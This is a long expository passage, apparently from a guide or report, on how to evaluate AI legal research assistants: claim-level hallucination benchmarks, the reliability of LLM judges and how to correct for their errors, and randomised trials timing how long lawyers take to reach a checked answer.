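| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: bad claims | GDPR: answers with a bad claim | Civil code: bad claims | Civil code: answers with a bad claim |
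|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
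| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |

When answers are long, many can contain a bad claim even if only a small share of claims are bad. If each of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR had an independent 1.5% chance of being bad, an answer with 17.9 claims would contain at least one bad claim about 24% of the time (1 − 0.985^17.9). In the actual results, 30 of 149 answers (20.1%) did.

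The observed rate is lower partly because bad claims cluster. The 30 answers with errors contained 51 bad claims, and half of those answers had more than one. Answers also varied a lot in length, and the short ones had fewer chances to err. For example, the two GPT-4 systems had almost identical claim-level error rates on the GDPR, but the one that wrote about twice as many claims had errors in 31% of its answers, compared with 20% for the other.

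The civil code figures for Llama and Mixtral with BM25 should be read cautiously. BM25 should retrieve the same passages whichever model writes the answer, but according to the benchmark, it found about 65% of the reference claims when paired with Llama or Mixtral and about 91% when paired with GPT-4 or GPT-5. Llama and Mixtral apparently received worse passages, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the models.

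### How reliable the labels are

Das and colleagues also report a strict rate, which counts only contradicted claims. They define the ordinary rate as counting both contradicted and unsupported claims, so the strict rate should never exceed it. But for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict answer-level rate is 16.6%, double the ordinary rate of 8.3%, and several other systems show the same pattern. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps the two rates check claims against different texts. A claim that contradicts the reference answer but agrees with a retrieved passage might then count only toward the strict rate.

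A worse problem with the strict rate is that the software was very bad at recognising contradictions. The researchers tested it on claims that the legal expert had already labelled. The expert had found seven contradicted claims about the GDPR, and the software's scores imply that it caught one of them and raised about 37 false alarms. On the civil code, it caught 8 of 24 and raised about 25 false alarms. Contradicted claims are the most likely to hurt a client, so an evaluator should ignore the automated count and have a lawyer read them.

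The expert also rejected a much larger share of claims than the software did. Of 453 GDPR claims, the expert found 158 (35%) unsupported or contradicted by the text. For the eight systems, the software rated 7% to 16% of GDPR claims as unsupported by the retrieved passages. The expert may have worked from a narrower text or an unusual sample of answers, but neither paper reconciles the figures.

Splitting answers into claims appears to be easier, although the evidence is inconsistent. Das and colleagues report that about 98% of the extracted claims were valid, but their totals are 838 valid claims out of 968, or 87%.

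### Questions written by a lawyer

The follow-up tested six of the systems on 142 new questions drafted by an outside legal expert, half on the GDPR and half on the civil code. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends held up. GPT models still generally made fewer errors than Llama models, but the previously leading system, GPT-5 with BM25, went from errors in 8.3% of its civil code answers to 33.8%, level with one of the Llama systems. GPT-4 with E5 had the lowest error rates on the new questions, 4.2% for the GDPR and 8.5% for the civil code.

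The 33.8% is based on 71 questions on the civil code and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The mix of questions doesn't explain it either, because the rate on general research questions alone rose from 10.2% to 30.8%. A likelier reason is that GPT-4 generated the original questions from the legal texts. Such questions tend to fit the passages that answer them more closely than the questions a lawyer asks when starting from a problem.

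The new set also had many more questions with a false premise, which often produced some of the highest error rates. One such question, from the original benchmark, asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. No such requirement exists, but many systems answered as if it did.

### Finding where an error began

A developer needs to know whether to fix the search or the language model. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) contains 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a correct answer and the passage that supports it. The systems searched 4,876 passages from a reference book for judges. A language model then judged whether each answer matched the correct answer and whether it was supported by the retrieved passages. The paper combines these results as follows.

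| Do the retrieved passages support the answer? | Is it correct? | Did the system retrieve the labelled passage? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Hallucination |
| Yes | No | No | Retrieval error |
| Yes | No | Yes | Reasoning error |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | No error |

Under this rule, a correct answer without support counts as a hallucination, because a lawyer couldn't verify it from the sources provided.

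The researchers combined three embedding models, which do the searching, with two language models. The embedding models made far more difference.

| Embedding model | Correct | Supported | Labelled passage retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 94% | 96% | 86% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 76.5% | 91.5% | 52% |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 74% | 87% | 53% |

Averaged over the three searches, Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct 82.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 80.7%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Butler and Butler disclose that they founded the company that makes the winning embedder. They also worded the questions to share as few words as possible with the supporting passages. This makes the test hard for word-matching methods such as BM25, which they didn't test. Das and colleagues, whose GDPR questions came from the regulation's text, found that BM25 retrieved more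 of the needed material than the embedder E5.

The split between retrieval and reasoning errors is less certain than the table suggests. With OpenAI's embedder, Gemini gave 77 correct answers, although the system had found the labelled passage for only 52 questions. Gemini therefore answered at least 25 questions correctly without the labelled passage, probably by using other passages that state the same rule. If such passages are common, some of the "retrieval errors" are reasoning errors, in which the model had an adequate passage and misread it.

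Butler and Butler also conclude that poor retrieval triggers many hallucinations. Their evidence is that unsupported answers were rarer with the best embedder. Their classification assigns the hallucination label before taking into account what the system retrieved, so it can't show whether poor retrieval caused a particular hallucination.

GPT-5.2 graded both its own answers and Gemini's. An internal review put its grading accuracy at 99%, though the paper doesn't report how many judgments the reviewers read. GPT-5.2 didn't obviously favour its own answers, since it marked them unsupported more often than Gemini's (11.3% against 5.7%). It could still have missed the kinds of errors that it tends to make itself.

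### A judge that copies how lawyers review

Lawyers have to write a model answer for every question in Legal RAG Bench. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) tried to evaluate answers without one. They asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work. The lawyers typically go through an answer statement by statement, check each against the source, ask whether it is relevant, and then look for anything missing. LeMAJ has a language model do the same with answers to questions about a contract. It labels each statement correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds the important points the answer left out.

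One question asked for a contract's payment terms. LeMAJ labelled two statements in the answer correct and one irrelevant, and flagged as missing the supplier's right to suspend its services if the customer pays late. The answer therefore scores 2/2 for correctness and 2/3 for completeness.

The researchers compared the judge's correctness scores with lawyers' scores on a five-point scale. The correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none, was 0.26 on the company's own contracts and 0.70 on a public set. They had added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers to the 150 in the public set, which gave the judge more errors to find. The other automated methods they tried did worse on the company's contracts, where none exceeded 0.17.

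On those contracts, LeMAJ's rounded score matched the lawyers' 95% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because typically more than 90% of the answers were fully correct. A judge that approved everything would have scored almost as well, so the 95% can't be compared directly with the correlation of 0.26.

Breaking answers into statements also helped human reviewers. Two lawyers agreed on correctness for 77% of answers when they graded whole answers and for 88% when they graded statement by statement. Agreement on relevance barely moved, from 53% to 54%. (These are simple percentages, without the correction for chance that kappa makes.)

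A high correctness score doesn't mean an answer is complete. In one test set, the lawyers marked 901 points correct, 24 incorrect, 362 irrelevant and 857 missing, so the answers were 97% correct but only 51% complete. The researchers also tried Claude Haiku, a small model, as a cheaper judge. Before they trained it for the task, it labeled no points incorrect and so missed all 24.

The researchers suggest using LeMAJ to decide which answers lawyers need to read. On the public set it cleared 51 of 150 answers, and lawyers gave those an average of 0.96 for correctness. Even with that average, a few of the cleared answers could be seriously wrong, and no lawyer would read them if a firm adopted the system.

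### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

An automated judge can agree with people on most answers and still report a misleading error rate. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automated judge and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes and agreed on 88.3% of them. But the judge marked 37.9% of the answers wrong, while the humans marked 28.0% wrong. The judge rejected many answers that were accurate but lacked detail.

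An evaluator can correct for this after measuring two properties of the judge on answers that people have graded. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from epidemiology, where doctors use imperfect tests to estimate how common a disease is. For error rates, it is:

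true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of a tool's answers as wrong. The corrected error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. At that rate, about 93 of 1,000 answers would be wrong. The judge would flag about 75 of those and about 45 of the 907 or so right answers, for a total of 120, which matches the original 12%.

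The correction adds uncertainty because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose the judge scored 1,000 answers, and lawyers graded a separate random sample of 200 to estimate those two rates. The table shows the approximate 95% margins of error for this example.

| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 12% | 2.0 points |
| Judge, corrected with the formula | 9.3% | 5.2 points |
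| The 200 hand-graded answers alone | 9.3% | 4.0 points |
| Hand-graded answers, adjusted by the judge | 9.3% | 3.2 points |

The judge's uncorrected scores give the narrowest margin of error, but it is centered on the wrong number. Correcting them with the formula gives a less precise estimate than using the lawyers' grades alone. Lee and colleagues work out when using a judge is better than human grading alone, and this judge isn't good enough.

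The last row uses another method, PPI++, which starts from the error rate in the hand-graded sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the large and small sets. In this example, using the judge helps about as much as hand-grading 120 more answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof that such methods can at best halve the number of human grades needed if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

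The formula can also give impossible results. If the same judge flagged only 3% of answers, the corrected error rate would be about −3%. This could happen by chance in a small sample, or because the judge behaves differently on these answers than on the ones lawyers used to test it.

An LLM judge can be much better at grading one model's answers than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 when it graded answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using measurements of the judge on one model to correct the other model's score led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

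### Retrieved text and governing law

Correcting for the judge's mistakes doesn't help if the judge compares answers with the wrong text. If it is given only the passages the tool retrieved, it could approve an answer that accurately reports law from the wrong period, such as the abortion answer or one that applies Brazil's later right to housing to 1999.

Incomplete passages cause similar trouble. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* gives the example of a question on whether Brazilian law exempts religious organisations from taxes. A search may return a fragment of Article 150 of the constitution that reads "religious entities and temples of any cult, including their assistance and charitable organizations". The ban on taxing these bodies is in the article's opening clause and the item above the fragment, so a judge that saw only the fragment could not tell whether the constitution protects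 religious bodies from tax or singles them out for it.

The evaluator can deal with this by checking each claim twice. The first check compares the claim with the passages the tool retrieved. The second compares it with text that a lawyer has confirmed was in force on the relevant date, along with the clauses that govern that text and any rulings that changed its meaning. A claim that passes only the first check suggests a fault in the search or the database. A claim that passes only the second may have come from the model's training, and the tool hasn't given the lawyer a source for it.

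The second comparison takes more work, because a lawyer must find the governing law for each question and recheck it whenever the law changes. Otherwise the reference can go out of date, as one did in the Vals study, and a judge that follows it will mark the correct answer wrong every time.

### Missing points and unsettled questions

The claim-level hallucination rate doesn't count omissions, because a missing exception leaves no claim to label. Deleting a risky sentence can lower the answer-level rate but never raise it. Even a judge that is told to look for omissions may not find them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations. They took complete notes and removed, added or altered one fact. Eight versions of a judge, all with access to the consultation transcript, scored each note with and without the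 error.

For added or altered facts, the judges preferred the correct note at rates between 0.79 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. For missing facts, the rates were only 0.50 to 0.63. Rewording the instructions or taking several votes didn't help much. Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. The most sensitive method found 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

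Legal research is harder in this respect because no transcript contains everything the answer should mention, so somebody has to draw up a list. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) takes the list from the issues in a court's judgment, including each side's arguments. Graders give one point if the answer addresses an issue and another if it reaches the right conclusion on it, and they accept legally equivalent arguments. Omitting an issue therefore lowers the score, but only if the issue is on the list.

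A list of issues also suits unsettled questions better than a single reference answer. If two appeals courts disagree and the reference follows one, an answer that follows the other will look wrong, and an answer that accurately describes the split may lose points too. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a similar concern about judges who consult language models on the meaning of words in legal texts. When the American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", the question presupposed a single correct answer.

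Test designers can let the judge model accept answers that differ from the reference solution. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, uses judge models that are instructed to credit a departure from that solution only if it is legally sound. This is fairer than requiring a match, but the judge model has to decide a point of law by itself, often on the questions where it is most likely to be wrong.

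Agreement among LLM judges can be misleading. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges and three people rate how comprehensively models analysed cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The LLM judges' agreement with each other was 0.41 and the people's was 0.09, on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. Yet each LLM judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the people's average rating (0.16 to 0.33). This is partly because the people disagreed over exact scores, which made their average too unstable for any judge to match closely. The people did agree on which of the three test setups was best.

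### Judges that repeat the model's mistakes

A model used as a judge is most likely to miss an error it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when it used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also underrated stronger models, whose correct answers differed from theirs.

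*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from the Thai bar exam. One question was about which partners a company called Charoen Food could claim against. An answer applied the rule on partners' liability to outsiders but overlooked the rule on their relations with each other, and reached the wrong conclusion. Two human graders marked the conclusion incorrect, but Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all accepted it as close enough to the reference answer.

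Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, which is the same decision that claim-level scoring requires. The subject was everyday language rather than law, and a majority vote of 100 people supplied the correct labels. To estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth, Kohli used this formula:

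effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so the error rates would probably be lower on clearer material.

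Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated with each other as judges from the same provider. Some evidence does favour panels, though. *GPBam* cites a study of German exam scripts in which three models together agreed with the examiners more closely than the best single model did. A panel may be worth the extra expense, but only a comparison with lawyers' grades can show whether it is, and that comparison should include answers the panel approved unanimously.

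### Retesting after an update

Automated scoring is most useful for comparing versions of the same product. A firm can ask the same 1,000 questions after every update, far more often than lawyers could grade the answers. Running a benchmark can be cheap, as it was for LegalCiteTrust. A program also applies the same instructions to every answer, and the developer can see which kinds of question the product now answers less well. Claim-level labels then show which sentences a lawyer should read.

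This consistency depends on keeping the judge the same. If the judge's provider updates the model during the year, a change in the score could come from the judge or from the legal research product. The evaluator should record the judge's version and instructions, and keep a set of hand-graded answers for testing any replacement.

An update to the tool can also change how well the same judge performs. The judge in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If a new version of the tool writes longer answers with correct details that the references lack, the judge might wrongly flag 10% of the right answers instead of 5%, even though the true error rate stays at 9.3%. It would then flag 16.5% of all answers, and the formula with the old sensitivity and specificity would give an estimated error rate of 15.4%. The firm would wrongly conclude that the update had made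 the tool much less reliable.

To catch this, lawyers need to grade a fresh random sample from each new version, including answers that the judge passed. If they read only the flagged answers, they can find the judge's false alarms but not the errors it missed.

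## Timing how long a lawyer takes to reach a checked answer

An AI legal research assistant saves time only if asking it a question and checking its answer takes less time than doing the research without it. Each check takes time, and Williams points out that a lawyer who doesn't know where a tool tends to fail must either verify everything or accept a significant risk. Williams calls this problem the "verification-value paradox", an existing term. To find out whether a tool saves time, an evaluator has to time the whole job, including the checking.

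### What to time

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| System latency | The lawyer submits a question | The tool finishes writing |
| Time to answer | The lawyer begins asking | The lawyer has an unchecked answer |
| Checking time | The lawyer begins verifying the answer | The lawyer decides whether to rely on it |
| Time to a checked answer | The lawyer begins asking | The lawyer has an answer that is verified and good enough to rely on |

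Latency is the easiest time to measure but the least useful for estimating how much time a lawyer saves. A tool that answers in 30 seconds instead of 90 saves only a minute on a job that may take an hour, although Vals AI describes the fast responses of Vincent AI, a research assistant from vLex, as "enabling immediate productivity gains". Lawyers can also do other work while a slow tool runs, so it helps to record their working time separately from the elapsed time.

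The time to reach a checked answer can include other people's work. If a junior lawyer hands an AI-assisted memo to a partner who then checks the citations, the partner's time is part of the total. Opposing lawyers may also do some of the checking. Verma describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 case in which a California appeals court declined to award sanctions money to the opposing lawyers, partly because they hadn't alerted the court to fabricated citations.

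### A break-even example

Suppose a lawyer needs 60 minutes to research a question without AI, including reading the sources. With an AI assistant, she can get an answer and read it in 7 minutes. The answer has eight citations. If she has to open each source and find the relevant passage herself, each one takes 5 minutes to check, for a total of 47 minutes. If the tool links to the exact passages, each takes 2 minutes, for a total of 23. (All these figures are invented.)

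| When the clock stops | She finds each passage | The tool links to each passage |
|---|---|---|
| She has read the answer | 7 minutes (88% saved) | 7 minutes (88% saved) |
| She has checked eight citations | 47 minutes (22% saved) | 23 minutes (62% saved) |
| She has also spent 15 minutes looking for missing authority | 62 minutes (3% lost) | 38 minutes (37% saved) |

A study that stopped timing at the first draft would report that the lawyer saved 53 minutes, but with the slower tool she saves only 13 minutes once she has checked the citations. The study would also rate the two tools as equally fast, although one takes twice as long to get her to checked citations. The last row matters because checking citations doesn't reveal a controlling case that the answer left out.

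The time saving disappears when each citation takes more than about 6.6 minutes to check ((60 − 7) / 8). At 5 minutes each, it disappears with the eleventh citation, so checking a long answer can take more time than the answer saves. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested RAG systems on questions about Canadian case law and found that the answers were often long and full of irrelevant or overly detailed claims.

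Software could handle the easy checks by confirming that the cases exist and the quotations are exact. If this took a minute off each 5-minute check, the total would fall from 47 minutes to 39. Verma similarly says that tools can reduce review time if they clearly separate the easy checks from the hard ones.

Wrong answers also add time. In the worst case, the lawyer finds an error after checking everything and has to start again without the tool, which adds 60 minutes. This would cancel the average saving if it happened with 22% of answers from the slower tool (13 / 60), or 62% with linked passages. Most errors probably wouldn't require starting over, so a real tool could be wrong more often than this and still save time.

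The time a lawyer needs without AI matters just as much. The law students and paralegal who wrote reference answers for Zhao and colleagues took two to three hours for a batch of eight questions, or about 15 to 23 minutes per question. The questions in a batch were variations on one problem, which must have made the work faster. But if a lawyer can answer a question in 20 minutes without AI, even the 23-minute route with AI is slower.

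The 2-minute check also has to be as good as the 5-minute one. As with the invented housing law, a linked passage can omit the exception that makes an answer wrong. A lawyer who reads only that passage finishes sooner but misses the exception.

### Choosing a design

Three randomised trials with law students show how much a trial's design can affect its results. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) tested GPT-4 on drafting tasks. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; results first released in March 2025) tested Vincent AI and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of helping people read a legal complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

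| | Choi and colleagues | Schwarcz and colleagues | Nielsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When students took part | June–August 2023 | October–November 2024 | January–April 2022 |
| Students | 59 | 127 | 206 |
| Work | Four drafting tasks | Six assignments for a junior lawyer | Questions about three complaints |
| AI help | GPT-4 | Vincent AI or o1-preview | Highlighted text, a one-sentence summary, or both |
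| Who got it | Every student, on two tasks | Every student, each tool on two tasks | Different students for each kind of help |
| Time | Students kept track | Students reported minutes | The website recorded it |

Nielsen and colleagues randomly assigned each student to work with highlighting, a summary, both or neither. This keeps the comparison simple, but it takes many participants to average out the large differences in people's reading speed. Alternatively, each participant can work both with and without AI. They need different questions each time, because a lawyer who has already researched a question will remember the answer.

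Schwarcz and colleagues handled this by rotating the tools among three groups, according to their trial registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024).

| Assignments | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | No AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
| 2 and 5 | Vincent AI | No AI | o1-preview |
| 3 and 6 | o1-preview | Vincent AI | No AI |

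Each assignment had a group working under each condition, and a group that happened to be fast affected all three conditions equally. But the groups always rotated in the same direction, so after the first assignment, students working without AI had always used o1-preview on the previous one. If they had grown used to its help, they may have worked more slowly without it. Adding three groups that went through the conditions in the reverse order would deal with this.

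Choi and colleagues had only two groups. Group A used GPT-4 for a complaint and a contract, and Group B used it for an employee handbook and a client memo. If Group A was faster even without GPT-4, the time savings on the complaint and contract would look too large and those on the other two tasks too small. The groups had similar grades and class years, but that doesn't rule out a difference in speed. The average saving across the four tasks is more reliable, because the two errors roughly cancel out.

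Choi and colleagues told students to imagine a "fee-sensitive client" and stop when they felt comfortable giving the work to a supervising attorney. That rule is realistic, but each student decides what is good enough, and the supervisor still has to check the work. For research answers, a second lawyer who doesn't know which tool produced an answer could decide whether it is fit to rely on. If it isn't, the first lawyer should fix it, and the extra time should count towards the total. Leaving failed answers out of the average would favour a tool that quickly produces many unusable answers.

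Schwarcz and colleagues combined speed and quality by dividing a quality score from 1 to 7 by the number of minutes the work took. This measure can rank a poor memo above a good one. A memo that scores 2 and takes 20 minutes gets 0.10 points per minute, while one that scores 6 and takes 90 minutes gets 0.07. An evaluator should report time and quality separately, or compare times only for work that meets a set standard.

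If a student is still working when a five-hour limit expires, researchers know only that the job takes more than five hours. Recording it as five hours understates the average, usually more so for the slower group. In the Choi trial, students without GPT-4 took an average of 244 minutes on the memo, with a standard deviation of 58. One standard deviation above average is just past the 300-minute limit, so many students were probably close to it, and the limit may have hidden part of the time GPT-4 saved. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) points out that if people with and without AI all ran up against the limit, their times would show no difference. Evaluators should report how many people ran out of time. They can also compare medians, which a limit doesn't affect as long as more than half of each group finishes.

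Completion times are usually skewed because a few people take far longer than the rest. Nielsen and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a test that compares people's ranks, so that one extremely slow student can't dominate the result. The same improvement can also be reported as two different percentages. Finishing in 30% less time means getting through about 43% more work per hour (1 / 0.70 ≈ 1.43).

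When students report their own times, those who expect AI to be faster may round down, because they know when they are using it. A website that records time avoids this, but it may count a lunch break as work. Nielsen and colleagues built one that also recorded clicks and scrolling, which can reveal long pauses.

### Time saved on drafting

GPT-4 made students faster on all four tasks in the 2023 trial. The grades are on a four-point scale, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

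| Task | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 | Time saved | Range | Change in grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 161 minutes | 122 minutes | 24% | 13–64 minutes | +0.17 |
| Contract | 70 minutes | 48 minutes | 32% | 11–34 minutes | +0.24 |
| Employee handbook section | 37 minutes | 29 minutes | 21% | 4–12 minutes | +0.07 |
| Client memo | 244 minutes | 216 minutes | 12% | 5–53 minutes | −0.07 |

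Only the grades on the contract task improved by more than chance could easily explain. The handbook section, on employees' rights to take breaks to pump breast milk, was the only task that required students to find the law themselves, so it is the closest to legal research. GPT-4 saved them about 8 minutes on it.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Students had to paste cases and statutes into GPT-4, and it rejected anything longer than two or three pages. The times also leave out about two hours of training videos and any work by the 22 students who dropped out and were replaced.

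In the Schwarcz trial, Vincent AI cut the time spent on five of the six assignments by 14% to 37%, and o1-preview cut it by 12% to 28%, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Quality improved on four of the six, by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and 10% to 28% with o1-preview. The quality of a nondisclosure agreement did not improve with AI, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed.

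The March 2025 version also reported productivity gains of up to 115% with Vincent AI and 140% with o1-preview, which is more than these times and scores seem to allow. Even if o1-preview's largest improvement in quality and largest cut in time came on the same assignment, the gain would be about 78% (1.28 / 0.72). For Vincent AI, it would be about 83%. The reported gains are probably higher because the researchers averaged each student's points per minute, which gives the fastest students a lot of influence.

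Suppose two students earn 5 points each, with or without AI. AI cuts one student's time from 30 minutes to 10 and the other's from 90 to 80. Their average time falls by 25%, from 60 minutes to 45. But their average productivity rises by 153%, from 0.11 points per minute to 0.28, almost entirely because of the student who took 10 minutes. The 2026 version of the paper reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%. The cuts in time are more useful to a firm estimating how many hours it might save.

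The students also didn't always reach a checked answer. Their work contained 3 hallucinations with Vincent AI and 11 with o1-preview. Each student completed two assignments under each condition, or 254 per tool (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). Both rates are low, and Vincent AI's was about the same as the rate for students working without AI. But somebody would still have to check all 254 assignments for each tool to find the errors, and the reported times don't include that work.

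There are some reasons to be cautious about the trial. The researchers registered it on December 20, 2024, more than six weeks after the students had finished, so the registration doesn't prove that they chose their measures before seeing any data. The registration also lists 153 participants, 26 more than the published number. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the study. OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools but no funding.

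Timing should include revision, because AI can affect the work differently at that stage. In a 2026 trial, about 100 Minnesota law students summarised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, those who used AI for the first step worked faster and did 50% to 70% better. They also did better on the second step, which everyone completed without AI. But when everyone used AI to revise, some of the strongest memos got worse, which a study that ended after the first step would have missed. The legal technology site Midwest Frontier AI notes that the revision step compared students who had AI from the start with students who had it only for the final edit.

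### Time saved on finding passages

Nielsen and colleagues came closer to measuring the work of checking. In their study, students answered detailed questions about three complaints, such as which state a company's address for service was in. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, while others saw the complaint itself with some words shaded blue. Darker shading marked words that had more influence on the model's summary.

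Students without AI took an average of 1,338 seconds, or about 22 minutes. Highlighting cut this by 30%, to 941 seconds, while summaries made no measurable difference. Students who had both were faster than those without AI but slower than those with highlighting alone, though the evidence that adding a summary slowed them down is weak. The questions required details that a one-sentence summary couldn't contain, so students with only a summary still had to search the document.

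Students in all four groups answered 85% to 88% of the factual questions correctly. The researchers call the groups' accuracy equivalent, but their test ruled out only differences larger than half a standard deviation, or about 7 percentage points. Highlighting could still have caused a smaller drop in accuracy that a lawyer would care about.

The AI help was also better than a user could normally expect. The researchers chose from the 58 complaints, out of 100, whose AI summaries two attorneys had both rated ready to publish. A misleading summary or badly placed highlighting might have slowed students down or caused mistakes. Two of the four authors worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the AI, but ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, paid for the study, and a contract guaranteed the researchers' academic freedom.

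Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that timed checking. Two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries for accuracy and writing quality. Highlighting based on the model's internal weights cut the time per document by 44%, from 148 seconds to 83. Highlighting the words that the summary shared with the document didn't help. Two people are too few to show how much time others would save, but the result supports the idea behind the break-even example, that directing a reader to the right text can make checking much faster.

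### From students to practising lawyers

Trials with students can show whether a tool speeds up a particular task under controlled conditions, but they are much less useful for predicting how many hours a firm will save. Students start from instructions someone else has written, often with the relevant sources attached. A practising lawyer may have to work out the legal question first, but already knows the leading cases in a familiar field.

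Experience could reduce the time AI saves, but trials with students have had mixed results. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that Vincent AI sped up lower-skilled students in particular, while Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4 saved slow and fast students roughly the same amount of time. Experienced lawyers might also spot a suspicious citation sooner, or they might check more because they know how much can go wrong.

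Experience can affect what people decide in legal tasks as well as how fast they work. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes matched experiments in which judges sided with a sympathetic defendant more often than law students did and paid less attention to precedent. *Judge AI* (2026) reports that the experimenters advised against using students to study how judges decide cases. Looking up a statute is different from deciding a case, but judging whether a case is similar enough to rely on also takes professional judgment.

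The students also had different incentives from practicing lawyers. Choi and colleagues paid each student a flat $300, which rewarded finishing quickly, while a lawyer who bills by the hour earns more by taking longer. Unlike lawyers, the students didn't risk sanctions if they skipped a check.

The evidence from practising lawyers is thinner. Nielsen and colleagues cite a 2024 field study of 202 legal professionals, who reported being more productive with a language model, but these were their own estimates. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned practising lawyers to current research assistants and timed how long they took to reach a checked answer.

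A firm could run its own timing study, but small savings are hard to detect. Suppose research without AI takes an average of 60 minutes, with a standard deviation of 30, and one group of lawyers uses the tool while another works without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 13-minute saving from the earlier example, the firm would need about 84 lawyers in each group. About a dozen in each would be enough to detect the 37-minute saving. The firm would need fewer lawyers if each one worked both with and without the tool on matched questions, because each lawyer's normal speed would then affect both sides of the comparison.

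## Asking lawyers whether they trust an answer and can audit it

Evaluators also question lawyers directly, because a timing study can't show why a lawyer stopped checking an answer. One who stopped after ten minutes may have been satisfied, confused or out of time. Interviews help evaluators find out what lawyers need from a tool, and questionnaires let them compare tools or groups of users. Both methods measure perceived auditability and trust, which can be high even when nobody has checked anything.

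### What lawyers say they need

Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, interviewed 22 legal professionals with an average of 16.5 years in the profession. The researchers demonstrated three experimental tools that use AI to find or highlight existing text but don't write anything new.

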